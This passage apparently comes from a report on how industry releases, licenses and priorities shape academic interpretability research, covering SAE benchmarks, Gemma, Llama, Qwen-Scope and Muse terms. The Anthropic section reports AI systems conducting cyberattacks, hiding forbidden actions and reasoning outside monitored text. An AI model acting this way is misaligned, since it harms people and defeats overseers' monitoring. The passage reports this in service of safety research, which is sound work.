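| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0–2) | Win rate against the SAE in steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
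| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50% by definition |
| SAE latent chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested | Not tested |

For steering, asking the model to include a concept worked far better than activating the corresponding SAE latent. In detection, even a classifier that only counts words beat an SAE latent chosen by its label. But the SAE steered better than the linear probe, which was among the best methods for detection.

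The SAE's detection score also depends on how researchers choose the latent. It rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose one, although steering did not improve. They accept that poor automatic labels explain at least part of the weak performance. The competing methods also had labelled examples of each concept. AxBench is therefore strong evidence against using SAEs to control a model when the concept is already known, but it does not test whether they are useful for discovering unknown concepts.

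Google's release still determined much of the study. Wu and colleagues preferred models with ready-made SAEs because this reduced their training costs. They could not use the SAEs for Gemma 2 27B because no public list of concepts existed for them. For the 2B model, they had to use SAEs trained on the base version. They also thanked Nanda for advice on selecting latents. They nevertheless reached an unfavourable conclusion about SAEs.

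### Google DeepMind lowers its priority for SAEs

In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and studying the basic science of SAEs. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

Its immediate reason was an experiment on recognizing harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers on 4,046 examples, using activations from the tuned Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources, including kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. They expected a classifier based on a few meaningful latents to generalize better than one that could use every number in the activation.

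The opposite happened. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. A single SAE latent could not fit the training examples. About 20 latents together did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

SAEs did help the team notice that harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets. Correcting these differences before the comparison may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned the formatting instead of the harm. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the correction slightly disadvantaged the SAEs, though they think they could have found the problem another way.

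Smith and colleagues found their own results disappointing but did not think those results alone justified a change of direction. They also relied on negative results from other projects, including the studies by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. In this case academics helped to change a developer's agenda, and one of their studies used tools the developer had given them.

The team speculated that the field was "over-invested" in SAEs, but it did not advise everyone to abandon them. It still saw a use for them in investigating unexplained behaviour, and it encouraged work on why they fail and on more efficient ways to train them.

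The team extended this argument on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Nanda, Engels and six colleagues. They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and now preferred safety problems on which they could measure progress. They thought they had made significant mistakes in 2024 by judging SAEs on the balance between sparsity and accurate reconstruction, and that they would have learned more from testing whether SAEs helped with a practical task.

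In its post, Google DeepMind explicitly appeals to researchers who share its goals, "both in industry and academia", to adopt this approach. This is one of the clearest examples of a developer trying to influence which questions academics ask. The team also says that some of the ideas that led it to the approach came from academics.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision* argued that choosing projects by their expected impact draws people away from important science, which often starts with curiosity. The commenter suggested that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted the practical value of a theory before inventing it. Another commenter, a longstanding sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, welcomed the change but blamed the approach's years of dominance partly on too much reverence for leading figures in the field. These are opinions from an online discussion, but they raise a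 reasonable concern about how a few prominent teams can affect a young field.

Google released Gemma Scope 2 less than three weeks after the post. Its team had deprioritized basic SAE research, yet it gave outsiders more SAEs than ever. Academics guided by the release could end up working on different things from those guided by the post's advice.

### Did academics follow?

There is no clear evidence that university researchers changed their questions because Google DeepMind did. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability as a research agenda and estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on it. That figure combines companies, universities and non-profits, and does not show what those people worked on before.

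*Pando*, the Carnegie Mellon study that tested interpretability tools against simpler methods, measures success on a practical task, much as Google's team recommends. But the Stanford team had taken a similar approach in AxBench two months before Google's March 2025 announcement, so Google's advice may not have influenced *Pando*.

Other researchers kept working on SAEs. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark published *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They suspected that Neuronpedia's automatic labels had made the SAEs look worse than they were, so they replaced the labels with tags that people had attached to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum.

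For each tag with at least 50 posts, the researchers looked for latents that were active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. They kept only the best matches and used them to steer the tuned Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32. With labels from several forums, steering with the SAEs worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

The two studies are compatible. AxBench sampled latents from a long list of automatic labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose latents that matched a human label well. Their concepts may also have been easier, because prompting scored higher with them than it had in AxBench. But easier concepts don't explain the whole improvement, because the SAEs nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, and they had not done so with Neuronpedia's labels.

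Jørgensen and Hansen also found that steering worked with both sparse and less sparse SAEs, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that the link between interpretable latents and good steering is strongest at low L0. Google's tools reduced the compute needed for the new experiment, which took less than a day on H100 hardware for most forums. But the question came from an academic disagreement, and the pair pursued it more than a year after Google's team had turned to other topics.

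A count of university papers on SAEs before and after March 2025 would be useful but hard to interpret. If the number fell, academics might have followed Google, or they might have read the same negative results and drawn the same conclusion. AxBench and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues came out shortly before Google's announcement, so the two explanations could not be distinguished by timing alone. Comparing groups with and without ties to Google would be more informative, though researchers with such ties may have had different interests from the start.

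### Anthropic's change in December 2026

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully by dividing them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now focuses on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalize.

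Lindsey's reasons come largely from Anthropic's experience with its newest models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

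The announcement is too recent for academics to have responded in print. They may also find this agenda harder to follow than the old one. Anyone with open weights can try to map a circuit, but investigating an incident involving Claude requires Claude's activations and records of what happened. Academics could study similar behaviour in open models, or work on general monitoring methods for Anthropic to test. Without access to the incidents, a developer's change of priorities could widen the gap between its research and theirs instead of changing what they study.

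### What studies of industry influence can show

Companies have become more influential in AI research as a whole. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which covers a broader group of "notable" models, found that industry produced nearly 90% of them in 2024, though universities remained the leading source of highly cited research.

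Companies are in a position to influence academics because they employ many of the researchers, pay for the largest experiments and help write a large share of the papers. Ai2, an organization whose mission is to release open models, warned in July 2026 that without open models and data, the technical direction of AI could become concentrated in a few companies.

Neither the figures nor the warning can show who chooses the questions in interpretability. The field is a small part of AI research and could differ from the average in either direction. It depends heavily on company models, but academics can do important work with a small model and little computing power. Shared authorship is an especially poor guide to who chose the questions. Classifying the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues as a collaboration between industry and academia would miss the fact that a Google mentor helped produce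 evidence against Google's own line of research.

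## What do the licenses allow?

An academic who downloads a model and SAEs for it may be accepting two different licenses. Google publishes both Gemma Scope suites under CC-BY-4.0, a standard license that lets anyone use, change and share the files, even commercially, if they credit Google and mark their changes. But the SAEs are of little use without Gemma 2 or Gemma 3, which Google releases under its own terms, including a list of forbidden uses. Qwen's SAEs have stricter terms than its models. Alibaba released the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that permits almost any use, but the SAEs come with a custom license and a statement restricting their use.

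Licenses vary more among older Qwen models. Most of the Qwen2.5 series is under Apache 2.0, but the 3B model is for non-commercial use only, and companies with more than 100 million monthly users need separate permission to use the 72B model.

Outsiders who train their own tools can often choose their own license. Kroonen (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, released an SAE under Apache 2.0. It covers the feed-forward output of layer 16, which Qwen-Scope doesn't, and took about four hours to train on one consumer graphics card. It was trained on only about 50 million tokens, so it is no substitute for Alibaba's full set. A group that dislikes the terms of an SAE can sometimes train another one, but it can't do the same with the model.

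### Llama: naming, outputs and the European exclusion

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) allows researchers to use, copy, modify and distribute the model free of charge. That covers the basic steps of interpretability research, such as recording activations or switching off a component. The best-known restriction doesn't affect universities, since it only requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a license.

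Anyone who distributes Llama or a modified version must also include a copy of the license and a short notice file, and display "Built with Llama" on a related web page or in the documentation. If they used Llama or its outputs to train or improve another AI model, that model's name must begin with "Llama". According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, this naming rule covers even a model that contains no part of Llama, if its developer trained it on text generated by Llama.

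An SAE probably falls under the naming rule too, because it is a small neural network trained on activations, which are arguably "results" of running Llama. The license doesn't define "AI model", so a researcher could argue that an SAE isn't one, but putting "Llama" at the start of the name is easier. Llama Scope, the Fudan University team's set of SAEs, already fits the rule.

Earlier Llama licenses were stricter. According to Meta, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses restrict using any part of the models, including their answers, to train another AI model, "LLM or otherwise". By that description, the Llama 3 license might not even allow training an SAE for Llama 3 8B, as Paulo and Belrose did. But the license text only bars using Llama 3 to improve other large language models, and an SAE is not a language model. Meta dropped the restriction with Llama 3.1 and now asks for attribution instead.

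In its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), Meta withholds the license for multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies whose main place of business is there. The Llama 3.2 policy has the same exclusion. Researchers can miss it if they read only the license, because Meta placed it in the acceptable use policy.

European academics can use the 1B and 3B models in the Llama 3.2 series, which process only text, but not the 11B and 90B vision models. Llama 3.3 70B is also text-only, so they can use it with Goodfire's SAEs or Anthropic's natural language autoencoder. They can't use any Llama 4 model because the whole series accepts images.

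It is less clear whether the exclusion covers universities. A public university isn't a company in the ordinary sense, but most of its researchers are individuals living in the EU. Meta says that an employee who lives in the EU may use the models at work for a company based elsewhere. By the same reasoning, someone who lives in France should be able to use them at work for a university in Basel, since Switzerland is not in the EU. A university in Strasbourg would have to argue that it isn't a "company". It could also ask Meta, which considers requests from researchers and academic institutions case by case.

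Europeans may still be end users of a product that contains an excluded model. A hosted research service run from the United States, such as NDIF, might therefore be able to offer them a Llama 4 model. But a researcher who rewrites a model's activations does far more than an ordinary end user, and Meta's examples don't cover that case.

If a licensee breaks the terms, Meta may end the license, and the licensee must then delete the Llama files. Meta doesn't ask licensees to delete modified versions, and it recognizes that researchers own the modifications they make. That ownership may be of little use without the license, because a fine-tuned model is mostly still Llama. A university would also lose its license if it sued Meta claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the university's intellectual property. This could matter to a university whose press believes Meta trained on its books.

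### Gemma: what counts as a derivative?

The main question for interpretability researchers in Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover Gemma 2 and 3, is what counts as a "Model Derivative". Google's definition has three parts:

- modifications of Gemma
- works based on Gemma
- other models that acquire patterns from Gemma's weights, operations or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma"

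Fine-tuned models clearly qualify, including the altered copies of Gemma 2 2B in the *Pando* study. So do the natural language autoencoders for Gemma 3, which are modified copies of the model.

It is harder to say whether SAEs count as derivatives of Gemma. Google mentions training on "intermediate data representations", which describes activations well, but only as a way of making another model behave like Gemma. An SAE reconstructs activation vectors and can't generate text as Gemma does. A transcoder fits the description better because it imitates one of Gemma's feed-forward blocks, and a full set of transcoders can replace all of them. Either could also be a "work based on Gemma", a phrase Google doesn't define, and someone could argue that even a steering vector is one.

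Anyone who distributes a derivative of Gemma must include Google's use restrictions in an enforceable agreement, give recipients a copy of the terms, mark the files they changed and add a notice file. These conditions conflict with CC-BY-4.0, which doesn't let people add restrictions when they pass files on. If an academic's SAE counts as a derivative, the academic can't simply release it under CC-BY-4.0 the way Google released Gemma Scope. Google's choice of license suggests that it doesn't mind SAEs circulating freely, but Google owns Gemma and needs nobody's permission, so others can't assume they may do the same.

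If a user breaches the Gemma agreement, Google may end it, and the user must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives. The Llama license requires the user to delete only the Llama files. A research group using Gemma could therefore have to withdraw the fine-tuned models behind a published paper, and perhaps its SAEs too, if they count as derivatives. Other groups that had already downloaded them would have their own agreements with Google and could presumably keep their copies.

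Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" when it reasonably believes that someone is breaking the terms. It can do this easily on its own servers, but weights on a university's disk are a file of numbers with no connection to Google, so it is hard to see how Google could disable them remotely.

Google counts offering Gemma over the internet as distribution, so hosted services such as Neuronpedia and NDIF must pass on the use restrictions for Gemma 2 and 3 to their users. They don't need to supply the notice file.

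The use restrictions could affect safety research. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* forbids using the model to facilitate crime, for example by giving instructions for making illegal substances. Researchers who study refusal, such as Galichin and colleagues, often generate such text on purpose. Text that stays in a laboratory's records hardly facilitates a crime, but publishing a model altered to stop refusing would be riskier, because Gemma's users must also not allow others to use it in forbidden ways. Google can also revise the policy after a researcher has downloaded the model.

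These conditions don't apply to Gemma 4. Google announced on 2 April 2026 that it was the first Gemma release under Apache 2.0 (*Gemma 4*, 2026). Researchers who publish a modified version must include the license, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed, but the license doesn't list forbidden uses or require them to delete anything. Google said that, among other reasons, it wanted to spare developers the need to "navigate prescriptive terms of service", which is a fair description of what they face with Gemma 3.

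Gemma's new license covers downloaded weights only. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked about using Gemma through Google's servers and was told that Google's API terms and a prohibited use policy apply there.

Google has not re-released its older models under Apache 2.0. Academics therefore have to choose between Gemma 3, which has Google's full suite of interpretability tools, and Gemma 4, which has simpler license terms but only tools made outside Google.

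### Muse Spark Open: a large model with a long license

By contrast, Meta released its largest current open model, a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, on 15 October under a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms", according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

Lambert (2026) summarizes the terms in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, from a newsletter about open models. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse", and users must follow an acceptable use policy. Companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue across their whole business need a separate agreement to deploy it. The conditions also cover derivatives and the model's outputs, which Lambert thinks makes it legally unclear whether anyone can safely train on text the model writes.

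The license permits internal research, so academics can study the model's activations and report what they find. Publishing a fine-tuned version or a set of SAEs goes beyond internal research and triggers the conditions on derivatives. The revenue limit could matter more to universities than the Llama license's limit of 700 million users, since many large universities take in more than $240 million a year. Whether the revenue limit affects them depends on how Meta defines a company and what counts as deploying the model.

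For most academics, hardware is the bigger obstacle. At 16-bit precision, the weights alone take about 1.6 terabytes, which would fill 21 H100 processors. Meta says that two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run the model, which implies a compressed version. Meta's smaller Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*, is licensed under Apache 2.0. A university that wants to publish modified weights would find Muse Glimmer much easier to work with, both legally and technically.

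### The Qwen-Scope restriction

The model card for one of the larger sets of SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* lists the license as "other", gives its name as "qwen" and links to a separate license file. Near the end of the card, under the heading "Caution", is a statement with four parts:

1. Nobody may use interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities".
2. Nobody may use them to create or spread harmful information that violates public order, good morals and "socialist core values". The examples are pornographic, violent, discriminatory and incendiary content.
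3. Violators lose their authorization automatically and bear all legal liability.
4. The project owner has the right of final interpretation.

Qwen repeats the statement on the card for its 27B SAEs.

The clumsy phrase "non-scientific research purposes" most likely means purposes other than scientific research. If so, the restriction doesn't apply to a researcher who suppresses a latent to test a hypothesis, whatever "interfere" means. "Interfere" may be a translation, since Chinese has a common verb that can mean either "interfere" or "intervene". If the intended meaning is "intervene", the restriction would cover every steering experiment, and researchers would need the exemption to run them.

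That reading creates a problem for other users. The technical paper on *Qwen-Scope* promotes the SAEs as tools for developing products, with examples ranging from changing the style of a story to training a model with the help of latents. A company that followed these examples would be changing a model's capabilities for a commercial purpose. Alibaba probably didn't mean to ban what its own paper recommends, so "interfere" may mean only "damage", but the statement is unclear on this point.

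It is also unclear whether the research exemption extends to the second part. The sentence can be read as banning only non-researchers from generating harmful content, or as banning everyone, which would forbid most experiments on refusal.

The phrase "socialist core values" refers to twelve official values of the Chinese state, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require providers to uphold them, so the phrase may be standard legal wording rather than something Alibaba wrote with foreign academics in mind. It still creates a problem for research on political censorship. For example, a researcher studying how Qwen avoids discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown might look for the latents involved and suppress them until the model gives an answer, which could well conflict with the official values.

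The table applies the statement to some ordinary experiments. The license file linked from the card also applies, so a group should read both the statement and the license file before publishing anything.

| Experiment with the SAEs | Status under the statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling latents, or recording which ones respond to ordinary text | Clearly allowed | It changes nothing in the model and creates no harmful text |
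| Detecting toxic passages in an existing collection | Clearly allowed | It only classifies text that already exists |
| Switching off latents to test a circuit, for a paper | Allowed on the most natural reading | The purpose is scientific research |
| Suppressing a latent to improve a university spin-off's product | Uncertain | The purpose is commercial, though Alibaba's own paper promotes such uses |
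| Suppressing refusal and recording the harmful answers | Uncertain | The research exemption may not cover harmful content |
| Steering the model to discuss politically sensitive events | Uncertain | Alibaba can decide what violates "socialist core values" |
| Publishing the harmful answers in full | Probably forbidden | It spreads the content outside the research group |

Automatic termination makes the uncertain cases worse. Google and Meta must decide to end a license, and the researcher would presumably hear about it. Under Alibaba's statement, a group could lose its authorization automatically and learn of it only if Alibaba later raised the matter. The right of final interpretation might not help Alibaba much in court, since judges in many countries interpret ambiguous standard terms against the party that wrote them. It would matter more in emails, where a small research group is unlikely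 to argue with a large company's lawyers.

Violating the statement should affect only a group's right to use the Qwen-Scope SAEs. The Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models have their own license, so the group could still study them with linear probes, steering vectors or SAEs it trained itself. Starting with those methods may be safer for a study of refusal or censorship.

### A European university publishes a model and its SAEs

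Suppose a university in Vienna wants to fine-tune a model on medical questions in German, train SAEs on the fine-tuned model, and publish both so others can check its findings. It is considering Gemma 4, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2.

| | Gemma 4 | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Apache 2.0 | Gemma Terms of Use | Llama 3.2 Community License |
| Can the university use the model? | Yes | Yes | Yes for the text-only models; doubtful for the vision models |
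| Conditions for publishing the fine-tuned model | Include the license, keep notices, mark changed files | Pass on the use restrictions and the terms, mark changed files, add a notice file | Include the license and a notice file, display "Built with Llama", start the name with "Llama" |
| Conditions for publishing the SAEs | Few or none | The same as for the model, if SAEs are derivatives | Probably a name starting with "Llama"; perhaps the other conditions too |
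| Can the SAEs go out under CC-BY-4.0? | Yes | Only if they are not derivatives | Probably, if the name follows the rule and they contain no part of Llama |
| What must the university delete if the developer ends the license? | Apache 2.0 has no such clause | The model, the fine-tuned version and perhaps the SAEs | The Llama files |

With Gemma 4, the university can publish immediately, and other researchers can reuse the files with few conditions. But the university would have no Google SAEs to compare its own with, so it would be harder to tell whether an unusual latent came from the fine-tuning or was already in the model.

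Gemma 3 allows that comparison. The university could even adapt Google's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to its medical model, which would take less computing power than training new ones but would require crediting Google under CC-BY-4.0. The cautious choice would be to attach the Gemma terms as well, even though the SAEs may not be derivatives. But anyone combining the SAEs with other files would then have to check whether the terms were compatible.

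A university in Vienna can use the 1B or 3B model of Llama 3.2 if it accepts names such as "Llama-3.2-3B-Vienna-SAE" for what it releases. A project on X-rays would need the 11B vision model, which the license doesn't let companies based in the EU use. The university could argue that it isn't a company, or write to Meta and wait for an answer. A partner university in Zurich could use the vision model, but sharing the work might not be simple. Meta tells companies outside the EU that their EU affiliates may not help develop or distribute anything with these models. Partner universities aren't corporate affiliates, and Meta's examples don't cover joint research projects.

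Training a model on text written by another model could add another condition. If the Vienna team used Llama 3.2 to write practice questions and then trained Gemma 4 on them, the finished model's name would have to begin with "Llama", even though Gemma is Google's model.

### Can developers enforce these terms?

It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. Copyright normally covers works that people create, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in a model. Developers can argue that their engineers made many creative decisions about the data and the training. Meta avoids the question by granting a license under whatever "intellectual property or other rights" it owns in the files.

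Even if copyright doesn't cover the weights, the terms may bind researchers as a contract. Meta has users click "I Accept", and both Meta and Google treat using the model as agreement. But a contract normally binds only those who accept it. If copyright covers the weights, Google can act against anyone who copies them without permission. To enforce a contract, it may have to show that the person agreed to the terms, which is difficult when they got the files from someone else. This may be why Google requires everyone who redistributes Gemma to pass on the restrictions, and defines "Gemma" to include copies from any source.

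A European university that used Llama 3.2 would have an agreement with Meta's Irish subsidiary, but California law would govern it and California courts would hear any disputes. Few research groups would want to test an ambiguous clause there, even if they expected to win.

Meta may never enforce the Muse license against academic researchers. Lambert calls the license complex and "unproven in court", and expects that many users will ignore it and that Meta will pursue only egregious violations. Lambert says almost nobody complied with Meta's earlier requirement to display "Built with Llama". Lambert dislikes such licenses, and the forecast concerns companies more than universities. It is plausible for academics too, because a missing notice file does Meta no harm and suing a university would look bad. Meta is more likely to ask researchers to take files down, or a university lawyer to advise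 against publishing them.

### Do licenses put researchers off?

Even an unenforced license can influence research if it leads cautious academics to choose another model. In an online discussion, *Can Llama3.2 Vision be used by researchers in europe?*, one participant pointed to the license's EU exclusion and wondered whether Meta would sue people for publishing research on the model. The comment is evidence of confusion, but it doesn't show that anyone gave up a project.

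The publication counts suggest that custom terms do not strongly deter researchers. Llama is among the most common families in *Modelpedia*, and Miller and colleagues found many papers that used the weights of Llama 2, although it came with one of Meta's stricter licenses. Lambert also thinks that licenses have not decided which models people adopt so far. Custom terms could still have deterred some researchers, because those who avoided Llama would not appear in its counts. Google's move to Apache 2.0 shows that the company thinks licenses matter to users, but its announcement mentions businesses and public institutions as well as researchers.

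The studies of mice and genes showed that restrictive terms can reduce research, but those terms were harsher than Gemma's and Llama's in ways that matter to academics. DuPont claimed rights in later discoveries, while Meta lets researchers own the modifications they make. Celera did not allow academics to redistribute its data, while Google and Meta allow redistribution of their models with conditions. Any effect of the Gemma and Llama terms is probably smaller and falls mostly on the release of modified models and tools, not on the analysis itself.

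Meta's European exclusion offers a way to measure the effect of a license. Researchers in Vienna and Zurich can download the same files and run them on the same hardware, but only those in Vienna have reason to doubt that they may use the Llama 3.2 vision models. Both may use the text-only models in the series. If the exclusion deters academics, the vision models should make up a smaller share of Llama 3.2 use in papers from EU universities than in papers from Swiss and British ones. Papers with authors from both sides would need separate analysis, which would also show whether EU researchers get around the exclusion by working with someone outside it.

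## Have releases stopped, and what happens to research when they do?

Developers have not stopped publishing weights. Meta launched a closed model in April 2026, then published two open models by mid-October. It now keeps its strongest model closed and releases a weaker one. Alibaba has also offered some models only through its own servers.

A developer may publish no new weights, publish them late or in an altered version, or shut down a hosted service. These interruptions affect research differently.

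| Event | Repeating published experiments | Starting new ones |
|---|---|---|
| No new weights | Possible for anyone with a copy of the old weights | Possible, but only on ageing models |
| Late or altered weights | Possible | Possible after the delay, though the results may not hold for the version most people use |
| Closure of a hosted service | Impossible, unless the weights are also public | Impossible, unless the weights are also public |

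Downloaded weights stay usable as long as a group can get software that loads them, but an old model becomes less useful because newer models do things it can't. For example, Anthropic's interpretability team now worries about models that solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and researchers can't study that ability in a model that lacks it.

Researchers can still study some questions using older model designs. In 2026, for example, they were still training GPT-2 models to study how language models learn grammar, seven years after OpenAI published the design. If releases stopped, the most affected research would be on the newest behaviours, many of which matter for safety.

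### Meta: closed in April, partly open by October

Meta introduced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. The Next Web (2026) noted that the model was closed, although Meta's Llama series had set the pattern for open releases. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported the same day that Meta planned to release a version under an open-source license. *Open Weight Durability*, a blog post about how long open releases can last, doubts that Meta had always intended this.

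Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later gave a safety reason for keeping the model closed. Wang told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, especially "around bio risk", and that other labs were running into the same problem as their models grew (quoted in Telecomlive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*).

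On 10 August Meta released the small open model Muse Glimmer. According to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), it can run on a computer with a single graphics card, so most university groups can use it. Constellation Research notes that Meta trained it by distillation, that is, on the outputs of another model, Muse Spark. Glimmer may therefore give the same answers as Muse Spark but compute them differently, so a circuit found in Glimmer is weak evidence about the larger model.

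Meta also promised to release the weights of a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, within "the next few weeks", as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) put it. Meta released them a little over nine weeks later. In the meantime, it released Muse Spark 1.3 but had not decided whether to publish that model's weights, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

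Two releases in one week in October showed the new pattern. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), dated 12 October, introduced the company's most capable models, which Meta offered through its API and coding product. Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

Wang explained the difference in a statement to the press. According to a paraphrase in Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026), Wang said that Meta usually doesn't open its strongest models, for reasons of both safety and capability, but that it intends to keep opening good ones. Kitson (2026) paraphrases him similarly in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, crediting Bloomberg. The capability reason is ambiguous. Wang may have meant that stronger models are more dangerous, or that Meta wants to keep their advantages for its own products.

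Kitson reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had recently suggested it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret, a view in some tension with the policy. Wang's word "usually" also allows exceptions in either direction.

### What a late or altered release costs researchers

Academics got the weights of a large Muse model, Muse Spark Open, 190 days after Muse Spark's debut. A research group that started work on it immediately and took a year to publish would report its results about 18 months after the debut. Meta had released two stronger generations, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, before the group could begin.

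A delay can have lasting effects, as it did for the genes that Celera restricted. Models lose relevance faster than genes do, so interpretability researchers who receive a model late may find that nobody uses it any more. They may still learn something general from it, but its value depends on how far the findings carry over to newer models.

The open version also differs from the one Meta hosts. Meta gave it extra safety training because people who download a model can run it without the filters that a company puts around a hosted one. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with this extra training, which lowered its score on a general index of model ability by about one point.

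The extra training may have changed the model's internals substantially even though it reduced the model's abilities only slightly. A researcher who traces how Muse Spark Open refuses a dangerous request may therefore be describing a mechanism that this training created and that the hosted model lacks. Outsiders can compare both models' answers to the same prompts, but they would need the hosted version's weights to compare activations. That comparison could show what safety training changes inside a very large model.

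Extra safety training matters less for other research questions. It probably has little effect on how the model adds numbers or tracks who did what in a story, although a careful research group would check this on a few examples of ordinary behaviour.

### Alibaba: hosted first, and sometimes hosted only

Alibaba's releases matter at least as much to interpretability as Meta's, since Qwen models are among the most common on Neuronpedia. Before Meta resumed its open releases, Alderson argued in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Alibaba was increasingly offering models first through its API, and some variants only there. Alderson doesn't list the models, so the post is better evidence of concern than of a measured trend.

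Later evidence, however, suggests that Alibaba has moved towards openness. In August, Reuters named its Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models, together with Kimi K3 from the Chinese start-up Moonshot and DeepSeek's V4-Flash. Alibaba had offered earlier flagships such as Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max only as hosted models.

A short delay between a model's hosted release and the release of its weights does little to slow interpretability research, because researchers often wait longer than that for suitable SAEs or transcoders. Gemma Scope 2, for example, came out nine months after Gemma 3. Researchers lose more when Alibaba never releases a variant's weights, because nobody outside the company can record its activations.

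The size of the open models also matters, because few university groups can run a flagship. *Qwen-Scope* covers no model with more than 35 billion parameters. If Alibaba kept publishing its flagships but stopped publishing small models, product developers might hardly notice, while many academics would lose the models they usually study. If it stopped publishing flagships instead, academics would still have models they can run, but fewer chances to test whether their findings hold at a larger scale.

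### When a host withdraws access

The best-known withdrawal is OpenAI's decision to end access to its Codex models, which wrote code from descriptions in English. OpenAI announced the decision in March 2023 and gave users only a few days' notice. Researchers had used Codex in many published studies, and no one outside OpenAI had the weights, so without access other groups could not have repeated those experiments. After complaints, OpenAI kept the models available through its access program for researchers.

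The Codex studies dealt with prompts and outputs because the API did not provide activations, so interpretability research lost little directly. The episode mattered more as a warning that a company can end a line of experiments at short notice, though it may reverse the decision if enough people object.

Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, had much milder consequences. Google removed it in autumn 2025 after US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented allegations of sexual misconduct against her. Google said it had never meant Gemma as a consumer tool for factual questions, and continued to offer it through an API. The weights also remained available for download, so researchers using Gemma Scope could carry on. Students or teachers without the hardware to run Gemma lost one way to try it.

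Goodfire published its Llama SAEs as well as hosting them. If a hosted service like this closes, a researcher with the SAEs, the Llama weights and enough processors can rebuild most of an experiment. But a group that relied on the service because it couldn't run a 70-billion-parameter model would have to find another host or switch to the 8-billion-parameter version.

The browse-only SAE results for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet are much more fragile. If OpenAI or Anthropic took the pages down, researchers could check what a cited latent responded to only from saved copies.

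Researchers can protect some of their work by saving activations, if the host lets them. At two bytes for each of the 5,120 numbers in Qwen3.5-27B's residual stream, the activations for one token at one layer take about 10 kilobytes:

    1 million tokens × 1 layer ≈ 10 gigabytes
    1 million tokens × 64 layers ≈ 655 gigabytes

With this saved data, a group could still train linear probes or a small SAE after the service closed. But it could no longer change an activation and see how the model's answer changed.

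### Pressure from governments

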